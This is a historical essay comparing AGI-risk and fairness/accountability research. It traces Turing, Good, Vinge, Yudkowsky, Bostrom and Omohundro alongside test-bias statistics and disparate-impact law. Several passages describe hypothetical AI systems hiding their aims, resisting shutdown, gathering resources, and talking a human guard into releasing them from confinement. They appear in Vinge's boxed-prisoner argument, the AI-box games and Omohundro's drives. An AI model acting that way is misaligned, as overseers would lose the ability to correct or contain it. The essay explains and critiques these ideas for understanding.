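# Two origins of concern about AI: long-term AGI risk, and fairness, accountability and transparency

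## The two groups, and how to tell whether one grew out of the other

Researchers who warn about AI fall roughly into two groups. AGI-risk researchers worry mainly about catastrophe, or about people losing control, once AI becomes far more capable than it is now. FAccT researchers, named after their main conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, study discrimination, opacity and unaccountable power in systems that companies and governments already use. Many writers call the first field "AI safety" and the second "AI ethics". Outsiders easily confuse the two. The quantum-computing expert Scott Aaronson went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022 and, as Häggström recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing. Writers also disagree about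 where the groups came from, particularly whether fear of AGI began as a branch of ordinary technology ethics.

A typical worry among AGI-risk researchers is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control regained only at extreme cost or not at all. Häggström gives the usual argument for how this could happen. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. It has similar reasons to gather resources, and to hide its aims while people could still stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that experts differ widely on how likely any of this is.

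A typical worry for FAccT researchers is a parole board buying software that rates how likely each prisoner is to reoffend. The ratings are too high for one racial group, the prisoners cannot find out how the software produced them, and neither the vendor nor the board will take responsibility for the result. According to the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, publicised failures such as racial bias in parole ratings led to wide acknowledgment that algorithmic bias is a serious problem. The term "AI ethics" usually covers other issues too, including deepfakes, copyright, privacy and the energy that AI consumes.

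The groups also publish in different places. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) takes AI ethics papers from two peer-reviewed conferences that both began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the study took many safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Much of the newest safety work appears first in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong.

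Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Häggström's argument about takeover depends on a machine being vastly superior to humans in the relevant abilities, which AGI would not have to be. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent tyranny would count even if everyone survived it.

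Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, users or society intend, but those parties may want different things. The maker of the parole software may have wanted a cheap product, the board fewer embarrassing releases, and the prisoners a fair hearing. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. People could also lose control without misalignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could disrupt human affairs badly enough for this to happen without any machine gaining control.

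The terms have also changed. A long-time safety researcher recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that "AI safety" used to be the most common name for technical work on existential risk, and that "alignment" had overtaken it by 2021. Anyone who searches old texts for today's terms will therefore miss some of this work.

Effective altruism and longtermism are also part of this history. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and expected-value reasoning (weighing each outcome by its probability) to decide how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues note in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) that critics fault AI safety for its ties to both. But someone who expects AGI within ten years can fear it for the sake of people alive today, without being a longtermist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh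 consider it an oversimplification to say that safety researchers are all longtermists, or that AI ethics is only about algorithmic fairness.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

People often tell the groups apart by time, with FAccT researchers as the "near-term" camp and AGI-risk researchers as the "long-term" one (Seth Baum's version is "presentists" and "futurists"). Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared the definitions then in use and found that the labels run together four separate choices about what to study:

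- Capabilities: the AI systems of today, or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: problems that researchers understand fairly well, or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: harms of every size, or mainly the very largest.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two are different things that "near" and "long" might mean, while the last two have more to do with why a researcher picks one topic over another. A single author can switch between them. For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy careers defined near-term issues by when they arise (society is grappling with them today) and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

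The confusion has affected public debate. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni attacked the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity, which he associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start work on the problem now, which a survey about dates could not settle.

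With today's technology, a government could build a surveillance system that identifies everyone who comes to a demonstration. Cameras across the capital would feed face-recognition software, which would match faces against the national identity register and send the police a list of names. Some people on the list would lose their jobs, and others would stay at home next time. After some years, no opposition party would form, because holding a meeting would reveal its members to the police. The officials who could dismantle the system would owe their posts to it, and a generation later hardly anyone in the country would have organised anything.

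This case is plainly "near-term" in the capabilities it requires. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, in a paper summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), use facial recognition as a standard example of a near-term concern. But the case belongs towards the long-term end in its impacts. Its claims differ in certainty, since anyone with access can count the arrests and the mistaken matches, while the claim about the demonstrators' children rests on a theory of how regimes last. How extreme the impacts are depends on how many governments copy the system. If enough of them did, and the result proved permanent, it would meet the definition of an existential risk without any AGI.

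A longtermist might object that "long-term" means centuries at least, not a few generations, and that someone would have to explain what keeps the regime in place for that long. That is a fair demand, but the disagreement is only about how long the impacts last. People can argue about that much more usefully once they stop calling the whole case near-term or long-term.

Prunkl and Whittlestone focus their own research on the lasting effects of current and moderately better AI because they think others have neglected this area. The University of Cambridge piece gives a practical reason to study it, the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict before it matures, and it is often too late to change them once they become visible. The piece recommends studying effects about five to fifteen years away, because present trends still offer some guidance over that period.

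Häggström instead argues that "long-term" has become misleading even as a statement about dates. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median arrival of transformative AI about three decades away. By mid-2024 many estimates had dropped to less than ten years, though he notes that they were shorter closer to Silicon Valley. He proposed abandoning the terminology.

The clusters are still real. Researchers who study the most extreme harms usually have to tolerate more speculation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this trade-off does a lot to keep the communities apart. For the history, though, capabilities are the dimension that matters most, so worrying decades ago about the lasting effects of the computers of the day did not by itself make an author a forerunner of AGI-risk research.

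### Three accounts of origin

The offshoot account holds that concern about AGI branched off from near-term technology ethics, as people who studied the harms of existing machines eventually asked the same questions about machines smarter than humans. Some descriptions of the field make this seem plausible by grouping the two concerns together, but that doesn't show that one grew out of the other. An essay in Public Seminar (2024) presents the end of civilisation as a topic that some people within AI ethics consider the most important, while most of their colleagues care more about risks to jobs, rights and individuals. Prunkl and Whittlestone likewise put both groups in one "AI ethics and society" community.

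The separate-origins account holds that each concern arose independently, among different people, and that the groups met later. Roytburg and Miller describe safety and ethics as "largely parallel tracks" that evolved in relative isolation, and they have measured the gap between them in published papers. Isolation today is weak evidence of separate origins, because groups with a common origin can also lose contact.

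On the common-source account, both groups descend from older fields. Bo and colleagues trace them to technology ethics, science and technology studies (research on how societies and technologies shape each other) and safety engineering. But in the same passage they trace AI safety to the writings of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on existential risk, and AI ethics to longer traditions of studying how algorithms affect society. Their paper is a survey of researchers' methods, so its history is brief and does not show who learned what from whom. The book they cite for technology ethics dates from 2016, eight years after the Yudkowsky text they cite for the roots of AI safety.

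The accounts can overlap, because any two fields that deal with computers share an ancestor if traced back far enough. The common-source account is interesting only if both groups drew on the source in question when they set their first questions.

### Four tests of descent

Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, complains that historians infer influence from resemblance far too often, and gives the following example. In 1895 the German jurist Georg Jellinek argued that the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 derived essentially from the bills of rights of American states, and he matched passages to prove it. Émile Boutmy, a French political scientist, answered in 1902 by comparing the Declaration with the French Enlightenment, above all Rousseau. National pride was involved on both sides. Later research found that the Declaration resulted from many intellectual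 compromises and had no single source. People arguing about the origins of AI concerns face similar temptations, because a field's origins can make it look better or worse.

Showing that one group grew out of the other requires evidence of contact between them. Citations and inherited methods are the obvious places to look, and sociology adds people and resources. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat new schools of thought as something like social movements. In their theory, such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status figures are unhappy with prevailing ideas, and more likely to succeed when it has access to funding and jobs, places where members can meet recruits, and a way of framing its ideas that appeals to people already in the field. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), an interview published by the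 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, itself an AGI-risk organisation, Frickel adds that new ideas win because their champions build networks and alliances for them. The theory concerns how movements emerge and succeed, so using it to show that one grew out of another is a stretch, but the same records of people, money and meeting places are useful for both purposes.

The three accounts lead one to expect different things:

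| Evidence | Offshoot | Separate origins | Common source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the founders cite | AGI-risk founders start from work on the ethics of existing technology | Each group's founders cite their own predecessors and seldom the other's | Founders of both groups start from the same older works |
| Where the people came from | Early AGI-risk researchers had worked in technology ethics | The founders come from different professions and circles | Founders of both groups came through the same older field |
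| Who paid and hosted them | Technology-ethics institutes, conferences or funders gave AGI-risk work its first home | Funders and hosts differ at the start; any sharing comes later | An older institution supported both before they parted |
| Which problems and methods they inherited | AGI-risk work begins by extending a present-day problem with the same tools | The first problems and tools differ; likenesses appear later | Both groups keep a recognisable problem or tool from the older field |

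An offshoot has to be younger than its parent. AGI worries appeared in print before the FAccT conference existed, but this alone does not refute the offshoot account. The supposed parent is near-term technology ethics in general, which could be much older than the conference.

Citations are the strongest evidence when they come from the founding texts, written before either group had a reason to be polite or rude about the other. A lack of citations is harder to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the fields work in isolation, one can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them, which is hard to distinguish from borrowing without credit.

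The backgrounds of people who are prominent today can be misleading evidence of how a field began. Aaronson came to safety from quantum computing and Häggström from mathematics, but both arrived after the field had formed, so we can learn little about its origins from their careers. The timing of funding and hosting matters too. Prunkl and Whittlestone, one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the other at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, presented their paper in 2020 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. This shows that researchers interested in advanced AI had a place at an AI ethics venue by then, but not whether anyone with that interest had helped start such venues.

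Shared problems are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because two groups that examine the same machines will run into the same difficulties independently. A shared method is better evidence, since researchers usually have to learn a technique from somebody. Bo and colleagues find that the two groups still differ in method. They report that interviews and participatory work with affected communities are more established in AI ethics, and that this tradition has developed largely in parallel to AI safety.

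Even a clear result on all four tests would not be proof. In *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a critique of the search for influences in intellectual history, Hyrkkänen argues that it is "practically impossible to prove intellectual influence". That may be too severe for a case this recent, where many of the founders left dated papers and some can still be asked. Still, it is a good reason to expect the tests to make one account more likely than another and leave some of the history open.

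## How concern about artificial general intelligence began

Novelists imagined machines taking over long before anyone built a computer. Scientists began to treat it as a serious possibility around 1951, when the British mathematician Alan Turing raised it in two talks. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, told the '51 Society in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage people should expect them to take control. He borrowed that last idea from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society destroys its machines for fear that they will evolve to replace it. (Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, also brought up Butler.)

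Turing gave the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. He mostly defended the view that a digital computer could count as a brain, but he added a warning, which Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019): "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". Turing thought people might stay in control by cutting the power at strategic moments, but would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. If the danger came at all, he expected it within the next thousand years.

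Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how machines could get so far ahead, which Turing had not done. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. They would never need to invent anything again, as long as the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

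Good cited three of his own earlier pieces on the intelligence explosion, the oldest a book review from 1951. His version is therefore about as old as Turing's talks, and since the two men knew each other, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. In the second piece, a 1959 lecture for IBM, he thought the explosion could end in either utopia or human extermination. He said of the machines, "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human ..." which today's researchers would call an alignment problem.

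Good was mostly an enthusiast, though. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He estimated the value of such a machine by starting from an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. The machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although Good admitted he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He changed his mind late in life. According to James Barrat, who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, Good noted in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a machine takeover.

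Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, took up Good's argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working there. He thought Good had understood the runaway growth in machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

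Vinge's paper already contains many of the arguments in the later debate about control. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge also thought it would not work to build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would build the dangerous version. He expected any ban to fail too, because the military and economic advantage was so great that a law would only ensure that someone else built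 the machines first.

### From hastening AI to making it safe

Vinge's Singularity appealed most to transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The Extropians, a group of libertarian-leaning transhumanists around the philosopher Max More, ran an email list from 1991 where people discussed life extension, nanotechnology, uploading minds to computers and superhuman AI. Most people on the list at the time were looking forward to the Singularity. The economist Robin Hanson posted there, as did Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers who later did most to make people worry about the Singularity.

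Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, aged twenty, to speed up the development of AI, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. In autobiographical posts from 2008, he explained that he hadn't been worried because he had assumed that if anything was objectively right, a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what it was and do it. He changed his mind over several years by asking what would happen if no such truth existed, or if the machine had no reason to care about it.

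Yudkowsky's first long answer was *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). It proposed a machine with a single top-level goal, "Friendliness", that would value everything else, including its own survival, only as a means to that goal. The machine would treat its programmers' statements about Friendliness as evidence of what they were trying to describe, as a student treats a teacher's imperfect explanation. If the programmers then said they had made a mistake, the machine would have a reason to take the correction into account. Yudkowsky later disowned the design as obsolete, but people still work on how to build a machine that accepts correction.

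Yudkowsky also started SL4, an email list for people who could already discuss the Singularity without shock. After an argument there in 2002 about whether an AI could safely be kept in a box, he offered to play the AI in a text conversation with someone who was sure they would never let it out. He won the first two games. He has never published the transcripts, so the games are weak evidence about machines, but they persuaded some people on the list that the human guard was the vulnerable point in the confinement Vinge had described.

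By 2005 the Institute had moved to Silicon Valley and was concentrating on the risks. The following year it began a series of public Singularity Summits, at first with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. According to an account of its views from before the name change, the Institute considered a robot rebellion science fiction. It thought the danger was that humans need scarce resources to survive and an indifferent AI might have other uses for them. It also suspected that AI was a software problem that would take new insight, and that faster hardware would not solve it. The later success of systems trained with enormous amounts of computing power counts against that guess.

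Bostrom brought the same concern into academic philosophy. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed machine intelligence beside nuclear war and nanotechnology as something that might determine whether humanity has a future. In one of its scenarios, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. The article appeared in a journal originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*, but in 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave this research a base at a university. Large donations from effective altruists came later.

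In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that machines with ordinary goals would come to seek power. The same year Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on AI to a book Bostrom co-edited on global catastrophes. Bostrom brought most of these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached far more readers than any earlier work on the subject.

The term "alignment" dates from about 2014. Yudkowsky's earlier term was "Friendly AI". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote in 2014 that his field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". People at MIRI have credited him with suggesting the word to them. MIRI put "aligning" in the title of its research agenda around the same time.

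### The argument, premise by premise

The early authors stressed different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines can come to exceed people at every intellectual task.
2. Such machines may improve themselves, or design better successors.
3. Being intelligent does not settle what a machine will aim at.
4. For most aims, it helps to have resources and to go on existing.
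5. What people stand to lose includes everyone who might ever live.

Some critics deny that machines are getting any closer to intelligence. In GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a self-described singularity sceptic argued that nobody had yet built a system that was even a little bit intelligent, and that what people admired in Apple's assistant Siri was the intelligence of the people who made it. This now looks wrong as a judgment of what machines can do, though it may still be right about who deserves the credit. Who deserves the credit doesn't affect Good's definition, which concerns performance. A machine that could out-plan every general and out-argue every lawyer would be just as dangerous if its engineers deserved all the credit.

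Vinge took more seriously two other doubters, the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose. He conceded that if either was right, the Singularity might never come. He conceded too much to Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. A program could lack understanding and still outperform everyone at everything. Penrose's claim would rule out such a program, because he holds that human mathematicians can see truths that no computation can reach. Few computer scientists accept this. The usual answer is that mathematicians make mistakes too, so nobody has shown that they have this ability.

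One objection to the idea of self-improvement is that it may run into diminishing returns. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor adds 5 more points, the next adds 2.5, and so on. The machines could keep improving forever without gaining more than 20 points in total. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose 2010 paper *The Singularity* credits Good with the basic argument, treats this as a real possibility. He and most AGI-risk researchers reply that nobody has given a reason for the limit to be near human level. Evolution stopped where it did because of things like the size of the birth canal and the energy that brains consume, which do not constrain a data centre.

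The argument may not need an intelligence explosion. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* contrasts several speeds of "takeoff", the passage from below human level to far above it. In a slow takeoff, the cleverest people can still work with the machines as equals, test them and reprogram them for some fifty years, though the machines eventually surpass everyone. Alexander accepts that there would then be little point in planning now for problems that later generations could handle with much better resources. Doubts about an explosion therefore leave the danger in place but remove much of the urgency, which was the subject of a good deal of the early literature.

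Yudkowsky had to persuade himself that intelligence does not determine goals. In 2012 Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truth sometimes reply that a really intelligent being would see that filling the world with paperclips is worthless, and stop. This reply works only if seeing that something is wrong is enough to motivate any mind. It doesn't seem to be enough for all humans, since some understand perfectly well what others think of cruelty and are cruel anyway.

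Critics have a better reply, which is that the thesis is only about what is possible. Engineers do not draw minds at random from all possible minds. They train them, test them and discard the ones that behave badly, so the fact that a highly intelligent machine obsessed with paperclips is conceivable is little evidence that anyone will build one. Defenders answer that the thesis was only meant to remove a false comfort, and that the risk of building such a machine comes from how hard it is to specify what one wants. John Danaher's summary of *Superintelligence* for the IEET, a transhumanist-leaning think tank, describes three ways Bostrom thought a powerful system could fail disastrously. In "perverse instantiation", the machine follows its instructions in a way its programmers would hate, for instance by paralysing everyone's facial muscles because they told it to make people smile. In "infrastructure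 profusion", it converts everything within reach into equipment for its task, as the solar-system calculator does. In "mind crime", it might simulate conscious beings to study them and then delete them.

The smiling example is somewhat less convincing now that machines can interpret ordinary requests better than the machine in the example does. It is still unclear whether training gives a machine the goals its trainers intended or goals that only look the same in every situation the trainers checked. This is an empirical question that Bostrom's thought experiments cannot settle.

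Omohundro argued that an AI system could be dangerous even without bad goals. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would have reason to resist being unplugged and to break into other computers for more processing power. It would also protect its goal from change, because with a different goal it would play less chess. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system unless its designers counteracted them.

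Real chess programs have been far better than any human for years, and none has tried to stay switched on. Omohundro could answer that they have no information about their power supply, but they still show that a machine can be highly skilled without making plans about the outside world. His argument assumes a machine that reasons about that world, pursues distant outcomes and never treats its task as finished. Designers could try to leave those features out. AGI-risk researchers usually respond as Vinge did to the idea of built-in rules: a machine that acts on its own over long periods is more useful than one that waits for instructions, so somebody will build it. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend less on the nature of intelligence and more on how companies and armies behave.

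The usual definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom's 2002 article and covers only extinction and permanent losses. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar needlessly high. A catastrophe that caused suffering across the planet but left survivors who could rebuild would fall into a lesser category of "endurable" risks, as would the worst violence of the past. A defender can fairly reply that the definition sorts disasters by whether recovery is possible and does not rank the victims' suffering. But that reply works less well for the way Bostrom used the definition a year later, when he argued that existential risks should take priority over practically everything else.

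### The sum in "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by asking how much well-being is lost when technological development is delayed. The question matters to utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, because stars constantly give off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives.

He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. With the technology he has in mind, each star could power about 10^42 computer operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10^17 operations per second, so the whole supercluster could run

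10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

minds at once. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay forfeits 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second. For readers who do not believe in simulated people, Bostrom offers a second estimate with 10^10 flesh-and-blood humans around each star. That gives 10^23 people per century, still more than ten trillion for every second of delay.

A civilisation that destroys itself loses everything, while one that delays progress loses only the period of the delay, which is short compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. Reducing the risk of destruction therefore matters more than speed, even though the losses from delay seem to favour rushing. According to Bostrom, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

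He gives no working for this figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let *p* be the chance of reaching the stars and *T* the number of years for which they stay usable. A delay of *d* years that raises the chance by 0.01 is worth it if

(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) > *pT*, which means that *d* < 0.01*T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01).

Since *p* + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, any delay shorter than 0.01*T* is acceptable, which is 10 million years if *T* is a billion years. If the chance of success starts at 50%, the acceptable delay nearly doubles. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the supercluster would hold 10^38 people or 10^23, because delay and extinction waste the same resource.

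Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk well ahead of expanding into space sooner. The title of his paper, "Astronomical Waste", misleads people about this. According to the reference article *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for what is lost by expanding late, but later writers mostly use it for what is lost by never expanding.

The conclusion depends on caring about people who may never exist. Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which we owe things to people who exist or will exist, but a population that never comes into existence is no loss to anyone. On this view, the loss from extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He puts that in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, and says that a person-affecting utilitarian should treat existential risk as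 very important but not overriding. But he adds that if people now alive have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy the cosmic future, for example through life extension, they have an enormous personal stake in it. They would want safety but also speed, since most of them would otherwise die of old age first. Bostrom's reasoning can therefore favor either slower or faster development, depending on whose lives count.

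#### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Someone who accepts the sum faces an awkward problem. Over a billion years, at 10^38 lives a century, the supercluster could hold 10^45 lives. A project with one chance in 10^30 of making the difference between that future and none would have an expected value of 10^15 lives, more than 100,000 times the present population of the Earth. Someone who strictly follows expected value should fund it even if the same money would certainly save everyone now alive. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his story, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number of victims so large that paying him has the higher expected value.

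Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to pay the mugger in Pascal's mugging, and he has said that his concern about AI does not rest on tiny probabilities, because he considers disaster likely. This is a good answer about the size of the risk, though each person may still have only a very small chance of affecting it. The same is true of voting and wearing a seat belt, which nobody calls Pascal's muggings. A one-in-a-million chance calculated by counting voters is different from a one-in-10^30 chance that someone has made up.

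One could also ignore probabilities below some threshold, or hold that value stops growing after a certain number of lives, but either policy has its own problems. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any method of ranking gambles must do one of three unattractive things: let tiny chances of huge gains dominate, sometimes pass up huge gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or rank the options inconsistently. So the problem arises for everyone, not only for people who worry about AI. Still, it is a reason to distrust a case for action that would fail if one of its figures were 10^10 instead of 10^45, and to prefer arguments about AGI that would persuade someone who cared only about the next fifty years.

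### What these authors cited

Good listed more than a hundred references in 1965, 29 of them to his own work. The rest are mainly on neuroscience, statistics and information retrieval. He mentioned "ethical problems", by which he meant whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one. For these he cited an essay of his own and one by the philosopher Michael Scriven. He did not cite Wiener, Turing or anything on discrimination or privacy.

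Nine of the thirty entries in Vinge's annotated list for *The Coming Technological Singularity* are science-fiction stories or novels. The list also includes work by Good, Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but nothing on computer ethics. Bostrom cited Vinge, Drexler, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on technology, and a standard work on utilitarianism on ethics. He thanked the moral philosophers John Broome and Roger Crisp, as well as Hanson from the Extropian list. A British Academy fellowship paid for his time.

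Some of these omissions are more informative than others. When Good wrote, there was almost no literature on computer ethics for him to cite. By 1993 students could take courses in the subject and buy textbooks on it, so Vinge's omission is more informative. *Astronomical Waste* is a short article about the value of future lives, and a footnote on data protection would have been out of place even if its author knew the subject well.

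Some of their topics overlapped with those of people who studied the social effects of computers. Good (1962) expected robots to cause unemployment, and thought the machines would need to make useful economic suggestions to compensate for the trouble they created. Vinge saw automation moving up to higher and higher levels of work. He also worried that technology for amplifying individual minds would create "a rather sinister elite", and warned that using group decision software in politics would just strengthen whoever made the rules. A FAccT researcher could have written that last remark, but Vinge made it as an aside in parentheses and cited nobody.

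None of these people came from computer ethics. Turing and Good were mathematicians, Omohundro had trained in physics, and Bostrom had been writing about probability and the end of the world. Contact with that field came later. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a handbook chapter together on the ethics of AI. In 2015 MIRI, which Yudkowsky had set up in 2000 to make AI arrive sooner, presented a paper on machines that accept correction at a workshop called Artificial Intelligence and Ethics.

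## How research on fairness, accountability and transparency began

People argued about unfair scores long before computers produced them. In 1964 an examiner for Illinois's fair employment commission found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant who had taken the company's five-minute screening test. The examiner objected that the test made no allowance for the disadvantages some applicants had grown up with. The Illinois Supreme Court later found that Myart had in fact passed, and declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

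The Civil Rights Act became law in 1964. It banned racial discrimination by universities that took federal money and by all but the smallest employers, so these universities and employers needed to know whether their tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the statistical research that followed and finds that it already contained many of the definitions of fairness now used in machine learning.

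Anne Cleary, who worked for the organisation behind the SAT, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Suppose a college uses one formula to predict every applicant's grades from test scores. The test is biased against a group if the formula consistently predicts lower grades than members of that group go on to earn. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little sign of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they got, which on her definition is an error in their favour.

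Robert Thorndike thought a test could meet Cleary's definition of fairness and still lead to unfair selection. In 1971 he proposed that each group's share of the places should match its share of the people who would succeed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that, among the people who would succeed, the same fraction should be selected from each group.

Richard Darlington had by then proved that such definitions conflict. Suppose group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with success, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with success. Cleary's definition then requires a correlation of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 between test scores and group membership, while Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition, under which group membership should make no difference to the scores of equally successful people, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The three figures are equal only if the test predicts success perfectly or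 the groups do not differ in success.

A journal of educational measurement devoted an issue to fairness in 1976, and then this line of research almost stopped. Its leading researchers had come to accept that choosing a definition of fairness required a value judgement that could not be made using statistics alone. In 1981, with no input from these researchers and no public debate, the US Employment Service began to rank each applicant only against others of the same ethnic group. Congress banned the practice ten years later.

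In 2016 computer scientists published a definition mathematically identical to Cole's under the name "equality of opportunity", though they may have arrived at it independently. Hutchinson and Mitchell wrote their history partly because machine-learning researchers had overlooked so much of the older work.

### Law and personal records

The legal idea of disparate impact is more clearly connected to present-day research. Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, had long kept its Black employees in the lowest-paid department. On the day the employment part of the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, it began requiring new applicants for any better job to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having finished high school. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal, whatever the company had intended, because the requirements shut out far more Black applicants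 than white ones and Duke Power had not shown that they were related to the work.

Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies added later, hiring one group at less than four-fifths the rate of another generally counts as evidence of disparate impact, and the employer then has to justify the test. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants, for example, the second rate is three-fifths of the first, which is below the threshold.

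Disparate impact doctrine suits software because it does not depend on intent, which software lacks. But Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (2016) that the doctrine may protect people less than they would hope. An employer can defend a hiring model by showing that it predicts performance, and it may predict performance well because past managers gave women worse reviews. Barocas had by then also helped to start the workshops that became the FAccT conference.

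The words "accountability" and "transparency" come more from arguments about government databases. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practices. Under the code, no organisation should keep personal records in secret. People should be able to see and correct their records, and stop anyone from using them for a new purpose without consent. Whoever kept the records should be responsible for their reliability. Congress wrote much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which applies to federal agencies.

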